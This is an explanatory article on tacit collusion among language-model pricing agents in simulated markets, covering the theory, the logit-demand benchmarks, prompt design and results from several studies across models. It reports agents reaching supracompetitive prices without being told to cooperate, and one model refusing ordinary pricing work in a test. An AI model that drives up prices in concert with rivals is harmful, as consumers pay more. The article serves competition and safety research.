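# Tacit collusion among language-model agents in market simulations

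## What tacit collusion is and what a group objective would be

Tacit collusion occurs when competing sellers or bidders hold prices at levels that favour them jointly, without any agreement or message between them. Economists have long studied it among human firms, and more recently researchers have looked for it among language models. They put two or more models into a simulated market, tell each one to earn as much as it can for its own firm, and record the prices. These often settle above the competitive level, although nobody told the models to cooperate. The results matter to competition authorities, and also to the more general question of whether a group of AI systems can pursue an aim that nobody gave to any of its members.

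### Two shops on one street

Suppose two bakeries on the same street sell the same loaf, which costs $1 to make. Every day a hundred people buy one loaf each from whichever shop is cheaper, and nobody will pay more than $3. A single owner of both shops would charge $3 and make $200 a day. The $3 is the monopoly price, the price one owner of all the firms would set to maximise their joint profit.

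Suppose instead that the shops have separate owners and both start at $3, with fifty customers and $100 of profit each. A baker who drops to $2.99 gets all one hundred customers and makes $199. The other baker now sells nothing, so it gains by cutting its price to $2.98. The cuts continue until the price is about $1, where a further cut would lose money. Economists call this the competitive price, or static Nash price, which is the price at which no seller gains by changing its own price in a one-round game. Any price above it is supracompetitive.

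Real products are rarely identical. If one bakery's bread is a little better, some customers will stay with it at a slightly higher price, so a rival's price cut wins fewer customers and the competitive price is somewhat above cost. Many simulated markets include this effect in their demand formula. Both sellers still do better when both charge a high price, but each is tempted to undercut the other because it would earn even more.

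### Why repetition matters

The bakers meet again tomorrow, and that changes the sum. Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues (2003), in *The Economics of Tacit Collusion*, a report for the European Commission, worked through the two-firm case. Suppose each baker charges $3 for as long as the other does, and drops to $1 for good after any cut. Let δ be the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 giving the weight a seller puts on next period's profit relative to this period's. Keeping to $3 is then worth

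100 + 100δ + 100δ² + … = 100 / (1 − δ).

Undercutting brings in almost $200 today and nothing afterwards. So keeping the high price is at least as profitable whenever 100 / (1 − δ) is at least 200, which means δ is at least 1/2. With n shops, each gets only 1/n of the joint profit, but a shop that undercuts still captures almost all of it, so the threshold rises to 1 − 1/n, or 2/3 for three shops.

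A threshold of one half is very low for sellers who reprice every day. A baker would gain from undercutting only if she valued tomorrow's dollar at less than fifty cents. In theory, frequent repricing makes high prices sustainable in almost any market. But pricing at $1 forever is also stable, and Ivaldi and colleagues conceded that theory gives little guidance on whether a particular industry will collude, or at what price. This is largely why researchers run experiments.

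The threat also has to be believable. Carrying it out must cost the undercutter more than the price cut brought in, and must be in the other sellers' own interest once the cut has happened. The bluntest threat is a permanent price war. Under a more forgiving reward-punishment strategy, a seller responds to a rival's price cut with low prices for a while, and to a rival's high price with high prices.

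None of this requires the bakers to speak to each other. Members of a cartel, by contrast, agree on what to charge, and courts look for that agreement. The U.S. Supreme Court (1993), in a case about cigarette prices, described tacit collusion as a process "not in itself unlawful" by which firms in a concentrated market recognise their shared interests and price accordingly. The distinction still applies when firms use pricing software. In *Old Crime, New Code*, a 2026 speech to lawyers, Daniel Glad, who leads criminal antitrust enforcement at the U.S. Justice Department, said that recent cases over shared pricing software depend on whether there was an agreement among the competitors themselves. If two programs only track each other's prices, there may be no such agreement.

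### Earlier pricing programs

The worry that software might collude tacitly is older than language models. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, studied Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error. A Q-learning program keeps a table with a score for every price it could charge in every situation. After each period it adjusts one score based on the profit it made. It usually charges the price with the best score but sometimes tries one at random, less often as time goes on. Even in the basic version of the experiment, where two programs chose among 15 prices and remembered only the previous period, each table held 3,375 scores.

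The programs learned to charge prices above the competitive level, even though they had no knowledge of the market, no instruction to collude and no way of communicating. Collusion is usually measured with the profit-gain index, which is achieved profit minus competitive profit, divided by monopoly profit minus competitive profit. An index of 0 means competition and 1 means full collusion. The programs scored between 0.70 and 0.90 across a wide range of learning settings.

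High prices could simply mean that the programs had learned badly. Waltman and Kaymak had earlier found raised prices even among programs with no memory, which cannot punish a rival for cutting its price. Calvano and colleagues therefore reserved the word "collusion" for high prices sustained by a reward-punishment scheme, and looked for one. Their programs priced close to the competitive level when they had no memory or put no weight on the future. When the experimenters forced one program to cut its price, the other cut too before both gradually returned to the old level.

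*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) uses a broader definition, which covers any supracompetitive outcome that learning algorithms produce without human design. The choice of definition sometimes determines whether a case counts as collusion. Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* describes work by Natalie Collina, Eshwar Arunachaleswaran, Aaron Roth and others on a seller that draws its prices at random from fixed probabilities and never reacts to its rival. Such a seller cannot threaten anyone, yet it can lead a well-behaved learning program to set high prices, and neither side then gains by switching to another strategy. A high price alone therefore does not show what is keeping it high. Jason Hartline, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, denies that the sellers in this example are colluding,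 because he thinks collusion has to be "a two-way thing".

Critics of the Q-learning results had two practical objections. One was that the programs learned too slowly. At the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried, the programs needed 850,000 periods on average to settle down, which is more than two thousand years for a shop that reprices once a day. Firms could train their programs in a simulation beforehand, but what a program learns with one partner transfers poorly to another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners, the profit-gain index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered in less than a tenth of the original learning time, so the earlier training helped, but that is still a long time for a firm that is losing money.

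The other objection was that a rival could exploit such a program. Calvano and colleagues thought there was little room for this after training, since each program was playing an almost optimal response to the other. But in *Adversarial Competition and Collusion in Algorithmic Markets*, Rocher, Tournier and de Montjoye (2023) built an attacker that first mapped how a trained program responded to each price, then chose the sequence of prices that earned the attacker most. Against a program of Calvano and colleagues' type, the attacker earned 0.363 per period and the program earned 0.229. The market differed slightly from the original (costs were zero and the price grid was finer), and the program had stopped learning, so a firm could have responded by retraining it. Still, few firms would want to deploy a program that a competitor can exploit in this way.

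In *Artificial Collusion*, Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022) disputed the finding itself. In a simplified market with two possible prices, they showed that Q-learning often fails to reach a collusive equilibrium, and that non-collusive strategies can produce the same dip and recovery after a forced price cut. The later journal version also criticises the set-up, in which both firms commit to the same algorithm, with the same settings and start time, even though the first alternative pricing rule the researchers tried outperforms it. They argue that firms would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise so closely.

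The two practical objections mostly don't apply to language models. Their developers have already trained them on enormous amounts of text, so a firm can use one immediately, and Fish and colleagues observed supracompetitive prices in runs of only 300 periods. Language models also handle a wide range of situations, which should make them harder to exploit than a fixed table of scores. The evidence for this second advantage is weaker, because it comes from the models' performance in other tasks and not from a test against an attacker like Rocher and colleagues'. According to Fish and colleagues, businesses that have already adopted generative AI for pricing include Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu.

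The point about synchronisation is harder to dismiss. Two sellers may behave alike simply because they are running the same model. Firms may well subscribe to the same popular model without any plan to match each other, so their shared choice no longer suggests a cartel.

### What a language-model agent consists of

A language-model agent is a language model that a small program runs in a loop. In every period the program sends the model a text, reads a price from the answer and charges that price in the simulated market. In Fish and colleagues' design, the text begins with a prompt prefix, the opening instructions that make maximising the user's long-run profit the agent's top priority. The prefix does not mention collusion or retaliation, and the agent is never told that its competitor is a computer.

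After the prefix, the prompt gives the product's cost and some wording meant to deter prices above a ceiling. It then gives the market history, which covers up to 100 past periods and includes all sellers' prices but only the agent's own sales and profits. It ends with the agent's notes from the previous period. The model replies with its reasoning, new notes and a price. Each call to a language model starts with no memory of earlier ones, so the agent can carry information from one period to the next only through the market history and these notes, which the prefix describes as "written by a previous copy of yourself".

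An aim could reside in several parts of this arrangement. The most obvious is the prefix, which asks for one firm's long-run profit. The model also brings tendencies of its own from training. It first learned to predict human writing, which presumably includes a good deal about business strategy, and its developers then trained it further towards answers that people find satisfactory. Fish and colleagues found that their agents were wary of price wars, and they regard it as an open question what in the training makes them so. The notes are a third possibility. An agent that writes down a plan to avoid a price war will read that plan as guidance in the next period, and in this way a run can acquire a goal that no experimenter wrote. (Experimenters can exploit this by replacing the notes and watching whether the price moves.)

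All of these places lie inside a single agent. The harder question is whether an aim could ever belong to several agents together.

### Group objectives and artifacts

A group objective is an aim that can be attributed to a set of agents together and that explains their conduct better than each agent's own instructions and situation do. For example, the members of a string quartet share the aim of playing one piece, which explains why the second violinist rests for long stretches. Drivers in a traffic jam produce the jam together but have no group objective, because each driver's aim of getting home and the width of the road are enough to explain what they do.

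Textbook tacit collusion, including threats and punishments, does not require a group objective, although colluding sellers can look like the quartet. Each baker compares two streams of her own profit and does not consider the joint profit. The sellers have a shared interest in high prices, as the Supreme Court put it, but that does not mean they share an aim. Even a convincing demonstration that language-model agents punish price cuts would therefore not settle whether they have a group objective. Better evidence would be an agent that gave up some of its own profit to raise the sellers' total, when neither its instructions nor fear of retaliation explained why.

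Glad argued that, in law, intent lies with the people who decide to contribute to a pricing system and rely on it. That may be the right rule for assigning blame, but it does not explain the resulting prices.

Some results are artifacts, meaning that they are produced by the wording, parameters or limits of the experiment and disappear when the experimenter changes these. In Calvano and colleagues' market, for example, the programs could choose only among 15 evenly spaced prices, and the exact competitive price was not one of them. Two programs that settled on the nearest price above it would have scored about 0.12 on the profit-gain index while competing as hard as the grid allowed. A score of 0.15 would therefore be almost no evidence of collusion, though 0.85 is far too high for rounding to explain. With language models, the wording of the instructions can also produce artifacts, because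 a phrase that seems harmless to its author may push prices up or down.

Ruling out artifacts does not establish a group objective. Even if high prices persist through every change of wording and market, each agent could still be pursuing its own firm's profit, as instructed. For each experiment, we therefore need to ask whether the outcome shows that the group has an objective, or only that each agent followed its instructions in a particular setting.

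A commons is a renewable resource, such as a fishery, that several agents draw on and can exhaust. Groups of language-model agents often take too much from a commons and ruin the stock, although all of them would have gained by holding back. If a general readiness to serve the group caused the high prices in market simulations, we would expect it to lead agents to preserve the commons too.

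## Building the simulated market and its benchmarks

To show that sellers are charging too much, a researcher has to know what they would charge if they competed. People can argue about that for years in a real market, but in a simulated market the researcher can calculate it, having written the demand formula. Many of the experiments with language models use the same formula with the same numbers, so they share one set of benchmark prices.

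### The demand formula

Fish and colleagues took over the market in which Q-learning programs had earlier learned to collude. Two firms sell similar products to 100 customers, and each firm sets one price per period for 300 periods. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026), a paper on simpler pricing algorithms, describes this kind of market as the standard benchmark environment of the field. If the firms charge p₁ and p₂, firm 1 sells

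q₁ = 100 × e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / [ e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + e^(0/0.25) ].

Economists call this logit demand. Each option has a weight, and customers divide among the options in proportion to the weights. The numerator is firm 1's weight, and the denominator is the sum of the weights of firm 1, firm 2 and the outside option, which is to buy nothing.

The 2 is the quality of the product, measured in dollars. At a price of $2, a product has a weight of e⁰ = 1, the same as buying nothing. The 0 in the last term is the value of that outside option, and a higher value would draw customers away from both firms. The 0.25 is the degree of differentiation, or how much customers care about things other than price. At 0.25, a firm that charges ten cents less than its rival sells about one and a half times as much. If it were close to zero, the cheaper firm would take every customer, as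 in the bakery example. The 100 only sets the scale. Fish and colleagues chose it because a language model seemed more likely to make sense of 80.4 units than of 0.804. Each unit costs $1 to make, so firm 1's profit is (p₁ − 1) × q₁.

Fish and colleagues also multiplied all amounts of money by 1, 3.2 or 10, using each multiplier in a third of the runs. A language model, unlike a Q-learning program, may behave differently when a product costs $10 rather than $1. The scaling also reduces the risk that a model recalls the benchmark prices from its training. Prices for the $1 version are in many published papers, but a product that costs $3.20 has no well-known answer. Fish and colleagues divide the prices they report by the multiplier, so the benchmarks below apply to every run.

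### The competitive and monopoly prices

A firm that raises its price earns more per unit but loses customers. With logit demand these two effects balance when

price = cost + 0.25 / (1 − the firm's share of the customers).

When both firms follow this rule at once, each charges $1.47, which is the competitive price. Each sells to about 47 of the 100 customers and makes $22.29.

A single owner of both firms would apply the same rule to their combined share, because a customer who switches from one product to the other still buys from the same owner. That gives a monopoly price of $1.92 and a profit of $33.75 per firm. The number of customers who buy nothing rises from about 6 to 27.

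A firm with a single product and no rival would charge about $1.80. This is less than $1.92 because the firm has no second product that its lost customers could buy instead.

### The gain from undercutting

Suppose both firms charge $1.92 and one considers cutting its price. If its rival stays at $1.92, the firm's best price is about $1.66.

| Situation | Price | Units sold | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
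| Both firms at the competitive price | $1.47 | 47.1 each | $22.29 each |
| Both firms at the monopoly price | $1.92 | 36.5 each | $33.75 each |
| Firm that undercuts a rival at $1.92 | $1.66 | 62.2 | $41.17 |
| The rival it undercuts | $1.92 | 21.7 | $20.09 |

The cut raises the undercutter's profit by 22% for one period. If the rival responds by charging the competitive price for good, the undercutter can do no better than charge it too, and makes $22.29 in every later period. With a discount factor of δ, keeping to the monopoly price is at least as profitable as undercutting when

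33.75 / (1 − δ) ≥ 41.17 + 22.29δ / (1 − δ).

Multiplying through by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (41.17 − 33.75) / (41.17 − 22.29) = 7.42 / 18.88 ≈ 0.39.

The threshold for the two bakeries was one half. It is lower here because undercutting adds only about a fifth to a firm's profit, whereas a baker could almost double hers. At a discount factor of 0.95, which is common in these experiments, charging the monopoly price is worth $675 in present value and undercutting about $465.

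The retaliation doesn't have to be permanent either. Suppose the rival charges the competitive price for one period and both firms then return to $1.92. The undercutter gains $7.42 now and loses $11.46 in the next period, so the threat deters undercutting whenever δ is above about 0.65. A firm that cares about its long-run profit therefore has a selfish reason to hold the monopoly price if it expects even brief retaliation.

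Published thresholds can differ because their models allow different price cuts. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, derive the same kind of formula, but in their model a firm can choose only between the collusive price and the competitive one. In the logit market, a firm that dropped its price all the way to $1.47 would make about $36.79, when a smaller cut could have made it $41.17. Their formula would then give a threshold of 0.21, which understates how patient a seller has to be. The simplification is harmless for their purpose, because they use the model only to predict the direction of effects.

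### The profit-gain index

With the numbers above, the profit-gain index is

(average profit per firm − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29).

In one period of a sample prompt from Fish and colleagues, each of the two sellers charged $1.80, sold 40.83 units and made $32.66. The index for that period is 10.37 / 11.46, or 0.90.

Not everyone calculates it this way. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026), a study of Q-learning programs, puts prices in the formula instead of profits. So does *EconEvals* (2025), a follow-up by Fish, Gonczarowski, Shorrer and others that tests newer language models in the same market. With prices, the period at $1.80 scores only 0.72. Keppo and colleagues report the percentage by which prices exceed the competitive level, which here would be 22%. The same two sellers could thus appear in three papers as 0.90, 0.72 and 22%, and a reader who compared the numbers directly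 would be misled. (On the percentage scale, full monopoly is only 31%.)

The two versions of the index differ most when sellers price above the monopoly level. If both charge $2.14, they lose so many customers that the profit-gain index drops to 0.71, the same as if both charged $1.70. The price version keeps rising past 1, except in *EconEvals*, which caps it at 1. The profit version is better for judging whether sellers benefit from their high prices, and the price version is better for judging how far those prices are from competitive ones.

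Average profit can also be high when one firm gains at the other's expense. In the undercutting example, one firm makes $41.17 and the other $20.09. Their average gives an index of 0.73, although the second firm earns less than it would under competition. The index is therefore best read together with each seller's prices and profits.

### What the agent sees

After the opening instructions, Fish and colleagues' prompt gives the model the product's cost and a price ceiling: "No customer would pay more than $4.51." The ceiling is 2.34 times the monopoly price, a multiplier the researchers drew at random between 1.5 and 2.5. The ceiling is meant to stop the model from wasting periods on absurd prices without revealing which prices are good. By the demand formula, a seller charging $4.51 would sell about 0.004 units, which rounds to zero in the market history.

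The notes come next, in two files, one for plans and one for insights. Whatever the model writes in a file replaces the previous contents, so a lesson lasts only if the model copies it forward each time. The market history follows, with the most recent period first. It covers only the last 100 periods, so by period 250 the agent has a record of a price war in period 20 only if its notes still mention it.

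The prompt ends with a template in which the model fills in its observations, new plans, new insights and price, in that order. The model therefore writes out its reasoning before it sets a price, which tends to help language models with complex problems. The template also gives the researchers text to analyse. If an answer does not fit the template, the program queries the model again, up to ten times. GPT-4, the OpenAI model used in the main experiment, needed a repeat in 0.3% of cases when the researchers tested it alone in the market.

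The rival's past prices may be the most important item in the prompt, because a seller cannot retaliate against a price cut it never sees. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, compared two ways of connecting a model to a market in which the cheaper seller takes every customer. In one, which resembles Fish and colleagues' design, the model saw the raw history, including the rival's prices, and set one price per period. Pairs of these agents could sustain high prices. In the other, the model saw a summary of how its own past prices had paid off. Every 25 periods it gave a set of probabilities, and a program drew prices from them. Pairs of these agents moved toward the competitive price. The two designs differ in several ways, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of seeing the rival's prices. But it does show that a result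 reported for GPT-4 or any other model also depends on the program around it.

### What the agent does not see

Fish and colleagues withhold the demand formula, so the agent has to learn from its own sales, as a real shop would. If the agent had the formula, it could solve for the benchmark prices directly, and the experiment would test its ability to do algebra.

They also do not specify who or what sets the rival's price. An agent that knew it was facing a copy of itself might reason that the copy would choose the same price it did, so both should choose the monopoly price. This reasoning could lead to high prices without any threat of retaliation, and the researchers could not easily distinguish it from ordinary tacit collusion. Withholding the information makes such reasoning less likely, though an agent may still guess that its rival is a copy.

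The prompt also omits the number of periods. If both sellers knew that period 300 was the last, either could undercut the other in it without fear of retaliation. Both would therefore expect competitive prices in period 300 whatever happened earlier, so neither could credibly threaten to punish a price cut in period 299, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period in turn.

Finally, the two agents cannot send each other messages. The researchers also used model services that exclude such queries from training, so information from one run could not reach another through a later version of the model. Any coordination must therefore happen through prices or come from what the agents already have in common.

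### Checking that the agent can set a price

High prices in a duopoly are weak evidence of collusion if the agents cannot price well. Two agents that do not understand the market might both charge $1.80 out of habit or by accident, which would give a profit-gain index of 0.90 without any collusion. Fish and colleagues therefore first put each candidate model in the market alone and checked whether it found the profit-maximising price, about $1.80. This is much easier than pricing against a rival, since no one responds to the agent's price and the same price always brings the same profit.

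Fish and colleagues ran each of five models alone in the market three times, for 300 periods each. GPT-4 found the right price in all three runs. It was near the optimum within 100 periods, and after that it captured 99% of the possible profit in 96% of periods. The other four models failed. Claude Instant settled on a wrong price in every run, and GPT-3.5 did so in one run of three. Llama 2 Chat 13B could not produce answers in the required form. Claude 2.1 refused to continue in two runs, in one case citing discomfort with pricing advice that might take advantage of consumers. If Fish and colleagues had put Claude Instant into a duopoly without this test, they could not have told whether its prices were a response to the rival or the same errors it made alone.

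Three runs are a small sample, but a later experiment on the role of the notes provided more. GPT-4 again priced alone, this time in twelve runs per condition. It found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with both files intact, in all 12 when the researchers erased the insights between periods, and in 11 when they erased the plans. When they erased both files, leaving only the market history, it found the price in only 6. The model still had to write the notes in every condition, so the difference comes from being unable to read them later, not from having less room to think.

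Most newer models pass the same check. *EconEvals* removed the rival by setting its price to infinity and deleting every mention of it. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet passed all three runs. Gemini 1.5 Pro passed two, and Gemini 2.5 Pro passed none, which makes the latter's duopoly prices hard to interpret. Selecting models that pass does not select for collusion, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 both passed but behaved very differently once they had a rival.

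Keppo and colleagues checked their main model, an open-weights version of DeepSeek-R1, in two ways. They first gave it the demand formula and asked for the best price in a single round, with unusual parameters so that it could not recall a published answer. In the single-owner version, it came within 5% of the right prices in 48 of 50 trials. In the two-seller version, one seller did so in 46 of 50 trials and the other in 42. The two-seller test is a useful addition because a model could be good at finding a monopoly price and still be unable to compete. They then hid the formula and let the model learn alone over repeated periods. It began too low, at $1.33 to $1.50, tried prices as high as $5, and settled on $1.82 by period 224.

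In later runs with another model, GPT-5-mini, they told pairs of agents to care only about the current period's profit, which should have led to a price of $1.47. The agents instead settled at about $1.05 on average. At that price each firm makes roughly $2.30, but either could have made about $7.90 by raising its own price to $1.33. The agents were therefore not maximising one-period profit, despite their instructions. Comparing these pairs with patient ones does not measure the effect of patience alone, because part of the gap comes from the impatient agents' mistake.

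### How a bad design shows itself

An agent with no clear basis for setting a price may copy a number from its prompt, and the price ceiling is an obvious candidate. How much this distorts the results depends on the market. In a market like the bakeries', the cheaper seller takes all the customers and everyone will pay up to the ceiling, so the ceiling is the monopoly price. An agent that copied it would appear to be colluding perfectly. Bichler and colleagues used this kind of market and observed agents that periodically returned to the ceiling while the rival priced just below them. In Fish and colleagues' market, an agent that copied the ceiling would sell nothing, and one of their agents wrote in its notes for period 12 that prices close to $4.51 had earned very little. The high prices in that market are therefore unlikely to come from copying. Moving the ceiling and checking whether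 prices move with it would be a more direct test.

Short runs can also produce false results. The agents' first prices are often little more than guesses (in one sample history the rival opens at $3.75), and even alone in the market the agents needed from 100 to more than 200 periods to find the best price. A duopoly run of 50 periods would mostly capture this search. Simpler learning programs are far slower. In Bichler and colleagues' experiments, markets made up only of programs that learn from their own profits took between 100,000 and 10 million periods to reach competitive prices, and anyone who stopped earlier could have mistaken slow learning for collusion. Fish and colleagues average over periods 251 to 300 to exclude the early search. They acknowledge that they studied only one time horizon, so prices might have moved again later.

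A researcher also needs a rule, fixed in advance, for deciding when prices have settled. Otherwise, they may be tempted to stop a run when the graph looks right. For the competence check, Fish and colleagues looked at the last 100 periods, set aside the highest and lowest tenth of prices, and required the rest to lie within 5% of the target. Keppo and colleagues used a looser rule for their duopolies, ending a run once the two sellers' prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 consecutive periods. Two sellers whose prices were falling together would meet this rule, but two holding steady at $1.75 and $1.90 would not. And because a run ends as soon as the sellers meet the condition, the data can't show whether a price war would have broken out in the next period.

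## Measuring the prices that sellers reach on their own

In their main experiment, Fish and colleagues put pairs of GPT-4 agents in the two-seller market to find out what prices and profits they would reach, and whether a small change in the instructions would alter the results. They averaged each seller's prices and profits over the last 50 of the 300 periods.

### Two versions of the instructions

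Fish and colleagues wrote two prompt prefixes, P1 and P2. In both, they state the long-run profit goal and then ask the agent to explore many pricing strategies. The rest of P1 only repeats the profit goal and adds that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". In P2, they also invite the agent to try "possibly risky or aggressive options" to gather data, note that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold", and ask the agent to settle on a strategy only when it is confident that no other would earn more.

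The researchers ran 21 markets with each prefix, giving both sellers in a market the same one. With either prefix, the sellers charged more than the competitive price of $1.47 and earned more than the competitive profit. The P2 sellers charged $1.69 on average and made $28.62 each. The P1 sellers charged substantially more, in some runs more than the monopoly price of $1.92, and their profits were close to the monopoly level of $33.75. A price difference this large would be very unlikely by chance (p < 0.00001). The evidence for a difference in profit is weaker (p < 0.05). The price test uses only one seller from each run, because two sellers who react to each other are not independent observations.

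Sellers can overshoot the monopoly price and still earn almost the monopoly profit, because profit changes very little near its peak. By the demand formula, two sellers who both charge $2.00 make $33.33 each, only 42 cents less than at $1.92.

P2 must have led to lower prices because of what its instructions emphasised, not because its agents knew more about demand. P2 contains a fact about demand that P1 leaves out, so Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents with no market history or notes whether a lower price sells more. Under both prefixes, the agents answered yes in 20 out of 20 trials. However, P2 differs from P1 in several phrases at once, so this experiment cannot show which of them lowered prices.

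These runs date from December 2023 and January 2024, and GPT-4 is now several generations old. The runs show that off-the-shelf language models could reach near-monopoly profits under ordinary-sounding instructions, but not whether newer models still do.

### The replication with GPT-5.2

In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the P1 half of the experiment with GPT-5.2, then OpenAI's flagship model. They used its "high" reasoning setting, which lets the model reason longer before it answers. They again did 21 runs of 300 periods. The average price was $1.79 and the average profit $27.19, so the sellers were still pricing well above the competitive level after two years of progress in the models.

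Fish and colleagues describe average price and average profit as both about halfway between the competitive and monopoly benchmarks. That is fair for profit, where the index is 0.43, but the index for price is about 0.70. The table shows these figures beside those for GPT-4 with P2. Both indices are calculated from the unrounded benchmarks.

| Sellers | Price | Price index | Profit per firm | Profit index |
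|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with P2, mean | $1.69 | 0.48 | $28.62 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5.2 with P1, mean | $1.79 | 0.70 | $27.19 | 0.43 |
| GPT-4 with P2, median | $1.66 | 0.42 | $28.36 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 with P1, median | $1.72 | 0.55 | $29.19 | 0.60 |

In the table, the GPT-5.2 sellers charged on average ten cents more than the GPT-4 sellers and earned $1.43 less, which shows that a higher average price can go with a lower average profit. The two groups differed in both model and prefix, so this comparison doesn't show which model is more inclined to collude. The GPT-4 runs with P1 are a better match. Those sellers earned close to the monopoly profit, so GPT-5.2 earned less for its users under the same instructions, although the replication also gave the agents a newer kind of memory.

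### How a higher price can earn less

If both sellers in every GPT-5.2 run had charged $1.79 in every period, each would have made $32.49, for a profit index of 0.89. They actually made about $5 less. When two sellers hold the same steady price below the monopoly level, the profit index is always higher than the price index, because the first few cents above the competitive price add the most profit. A profit index well below the price index therefore suggests that the sellers charged different prices or changed their prices over time, which the average price doesn't show.

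It could be hiding prices that overshot $1.92. Sellers lose little profit by going slightly above that price, as the P1 runs with GPT-4 showed, but the losses grow quickly beyond it. At $2.35 each seller makes about $22.30, the same as at the competitive price of $1.47, so the profit index is 0 while the uncapped price index is 1.94. A researcher who saw only the price index would conclude that the sellers had colluded very successfully.

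The two sellers' prices could also have diverged. Suppose one charges $1.60 and the other $1.98, which again averages $1.79. The lower-priced seller makes $42.24 and the higher-priced one $15.09, so the profit index is only 0.56. The higher-priced seller would have been better off under competition. It would be strange to say this pair holds prices at a level that favours them jointly, even though their average price is the same as if both charged $1.79.

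The mean price for GPT-5.2 is seven cents above the median, and its mean profit is $2.00 below the median. A few runs with very high prices and poor profits would produce this pattern. The GPT-5.2 sellers had a higher median price and a higher median profit than the GPT-4 sellers with P2. So the typical GPT-5.2 market probably went quite well for the sellers, while a minority went badly enough to pull down the mean profit.

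The price and profit indices can differ in markets like the logit one, where customers can leave without buying. In the winner-takes-all market that Bichler and colleagues used, no customer leaves while the price is below the ceiling, so a higher selling price always means more joint profit and the two indices are equal.

### Differences between models

*EconEvals* provides the widest comparison of models in the two-seller market. Its price index is capped, so a monopoly price and one far above it get the same score. The agent also uses software tools to look up the price record and its own notes, whereas in the original design it received everything in one prompt. Most models had 21 runs, and GPT-4.1 had 12.

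Among OpenAI's models, GPT-4o scored 0.71, GPT-4.1 scored 0.32 and GPT-5 scored 0.04, which corresponds to a price about two cents above the competitive one. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.42 and Claude 4 Sonnet 0.14. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.46 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.29, though Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed the test of pricing alone. Individual runs varied a lot, with standard deviations of 0.39 for Gemini 1.5 Pro and 0.28 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the 0.04 gap between those two models is not meaningful. The 0.67 gap between GPT-4o and GPT-5 is much too large to attribute to this variation.

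In all three families the newer models priced closer to the competitive level. The GPT-5.2 replication points in the other direction, so the trend doesn't establish that collusion is declining as models improve. GPT-5.2 is newer than GPT-5, yet it reached a price index of about 0.70. The two experiments differ in the model, the reasoning setting (medium for GPT-5, high for GPT-5.2) and the program around the model, and any of these could explain the result. *EconEvals* describes its results on collusion as preliminary, and the whole comparison between generations seems preliminary to me too.

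Models from other developers also reach supracompetitive prices. Keppo and colleagues found them in pairs of patient DeepSeek-R1 sellers, and again when they repeated the test with a recent closed-source model. In the most detailed comparison, *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) put four sellers in a logit market and gave them a record of the last 20 periods, a shortened version of P1, and notes limited to 40 words for plans and 40 for insights. Lee used the cheapest model from each of four developers, set to its lowest available reasoning level. With four sellers, the competitive price falls to $1.33 and the monopoly price rises to $2.05. The table shows the markets in which all four sellers ran the same model, with 20 runs of 200 periods each. Lee counted a run as settled if prices changed in at most five of its last 50 periods.

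| Model running all four sellers | Mean price | Price index | Profit index | Runs that settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.91 | 0.80 | 0.79 | 19 of 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2.29 | 1.33 | 0.72 | 19 of 20 |
| DeepSeek Flash | $1.51 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 14 of 20 |
| GPT-5 nano | $2.62 | 1.78 | −0.15 | 0 of 20 |

GPT-5 nano would rank as the most collusive of the four models on price alone, but its sellers earned less than they would have by competing. In 14 of the 20 runs, prices drifted to between $2.80 and $3.20, and in two others they fell below cost. The agents' plans contained no calculation of profit, only a rule to stay near rivals' prices and adjust when the gap grew too wide, so the market followed whichever seller had moved last. The high prices were worse for customers than a cartel's would have been, because customers either paid more than the monopoly price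 or didn't buy. A competition authority would care about that harm, but it isn't evidence that the sellers had found a way to increase their profits.

Four of the Gemini runs failed differently. In each, all four sellers stayed at $3.00, the opening price of every Gemini seller. With 100 customers, each seller would make about $3.41 per period at that price, compared with $8.15 under competition and $20.11 at the monopoly price. A seller that alone cut its price to about $1.79 would have made roughly $54 in that period, but the agents described the situation in their notes as a stable cooperative equilibrium that no firm had any reason to leave. These four runs also lower Gemini's average profit index to 0.72, compared with a median of 0.87.

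The Claude markets come closest to the textbook picture of collusion. By about period 15, the four sellers had reached a common price between $1.75 and $2.25, and they kept to it. The profit index was at least 0.6 in 17 of the 20 runs. In half of the DeepSeek runs, the sellers undercut each other a cent at a time until they were near the competitive price, and in the other half they stopped between $1.60 and $2.20. DeepSeek's average price of $1.51 falls between these two groups and describes neither, so readers need to see the individual runs.

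Lee concludes that the propensity to collude is a property of the model. The data support this within one fixed design, where all four models had the same prompt, market and history format. It would be a mistake to extend the conclusion to a whole family of models, because models from the same developer can behave differently. Claude 4 Sonnet priced near the competitive level in *EconEvals* with one rival, while Claude Haiku 4.5 earned most of the monopoly gain with three rivals, although economic theory predicts that collusion gets harder as the number of sellers grows.

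### An outcome with several possible causes

These experiments establish that language-model sellers often reach supracompetitive prices within a few hundred periods, without exchanging messages or being told to cooperate. The finding holds for models from several developers, though GPT-5 in *EconEvals* is a clear exception. It concerns the prices sellers end up charging. Bichler and colleagues report similar outcomes but avoid calling them "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law.

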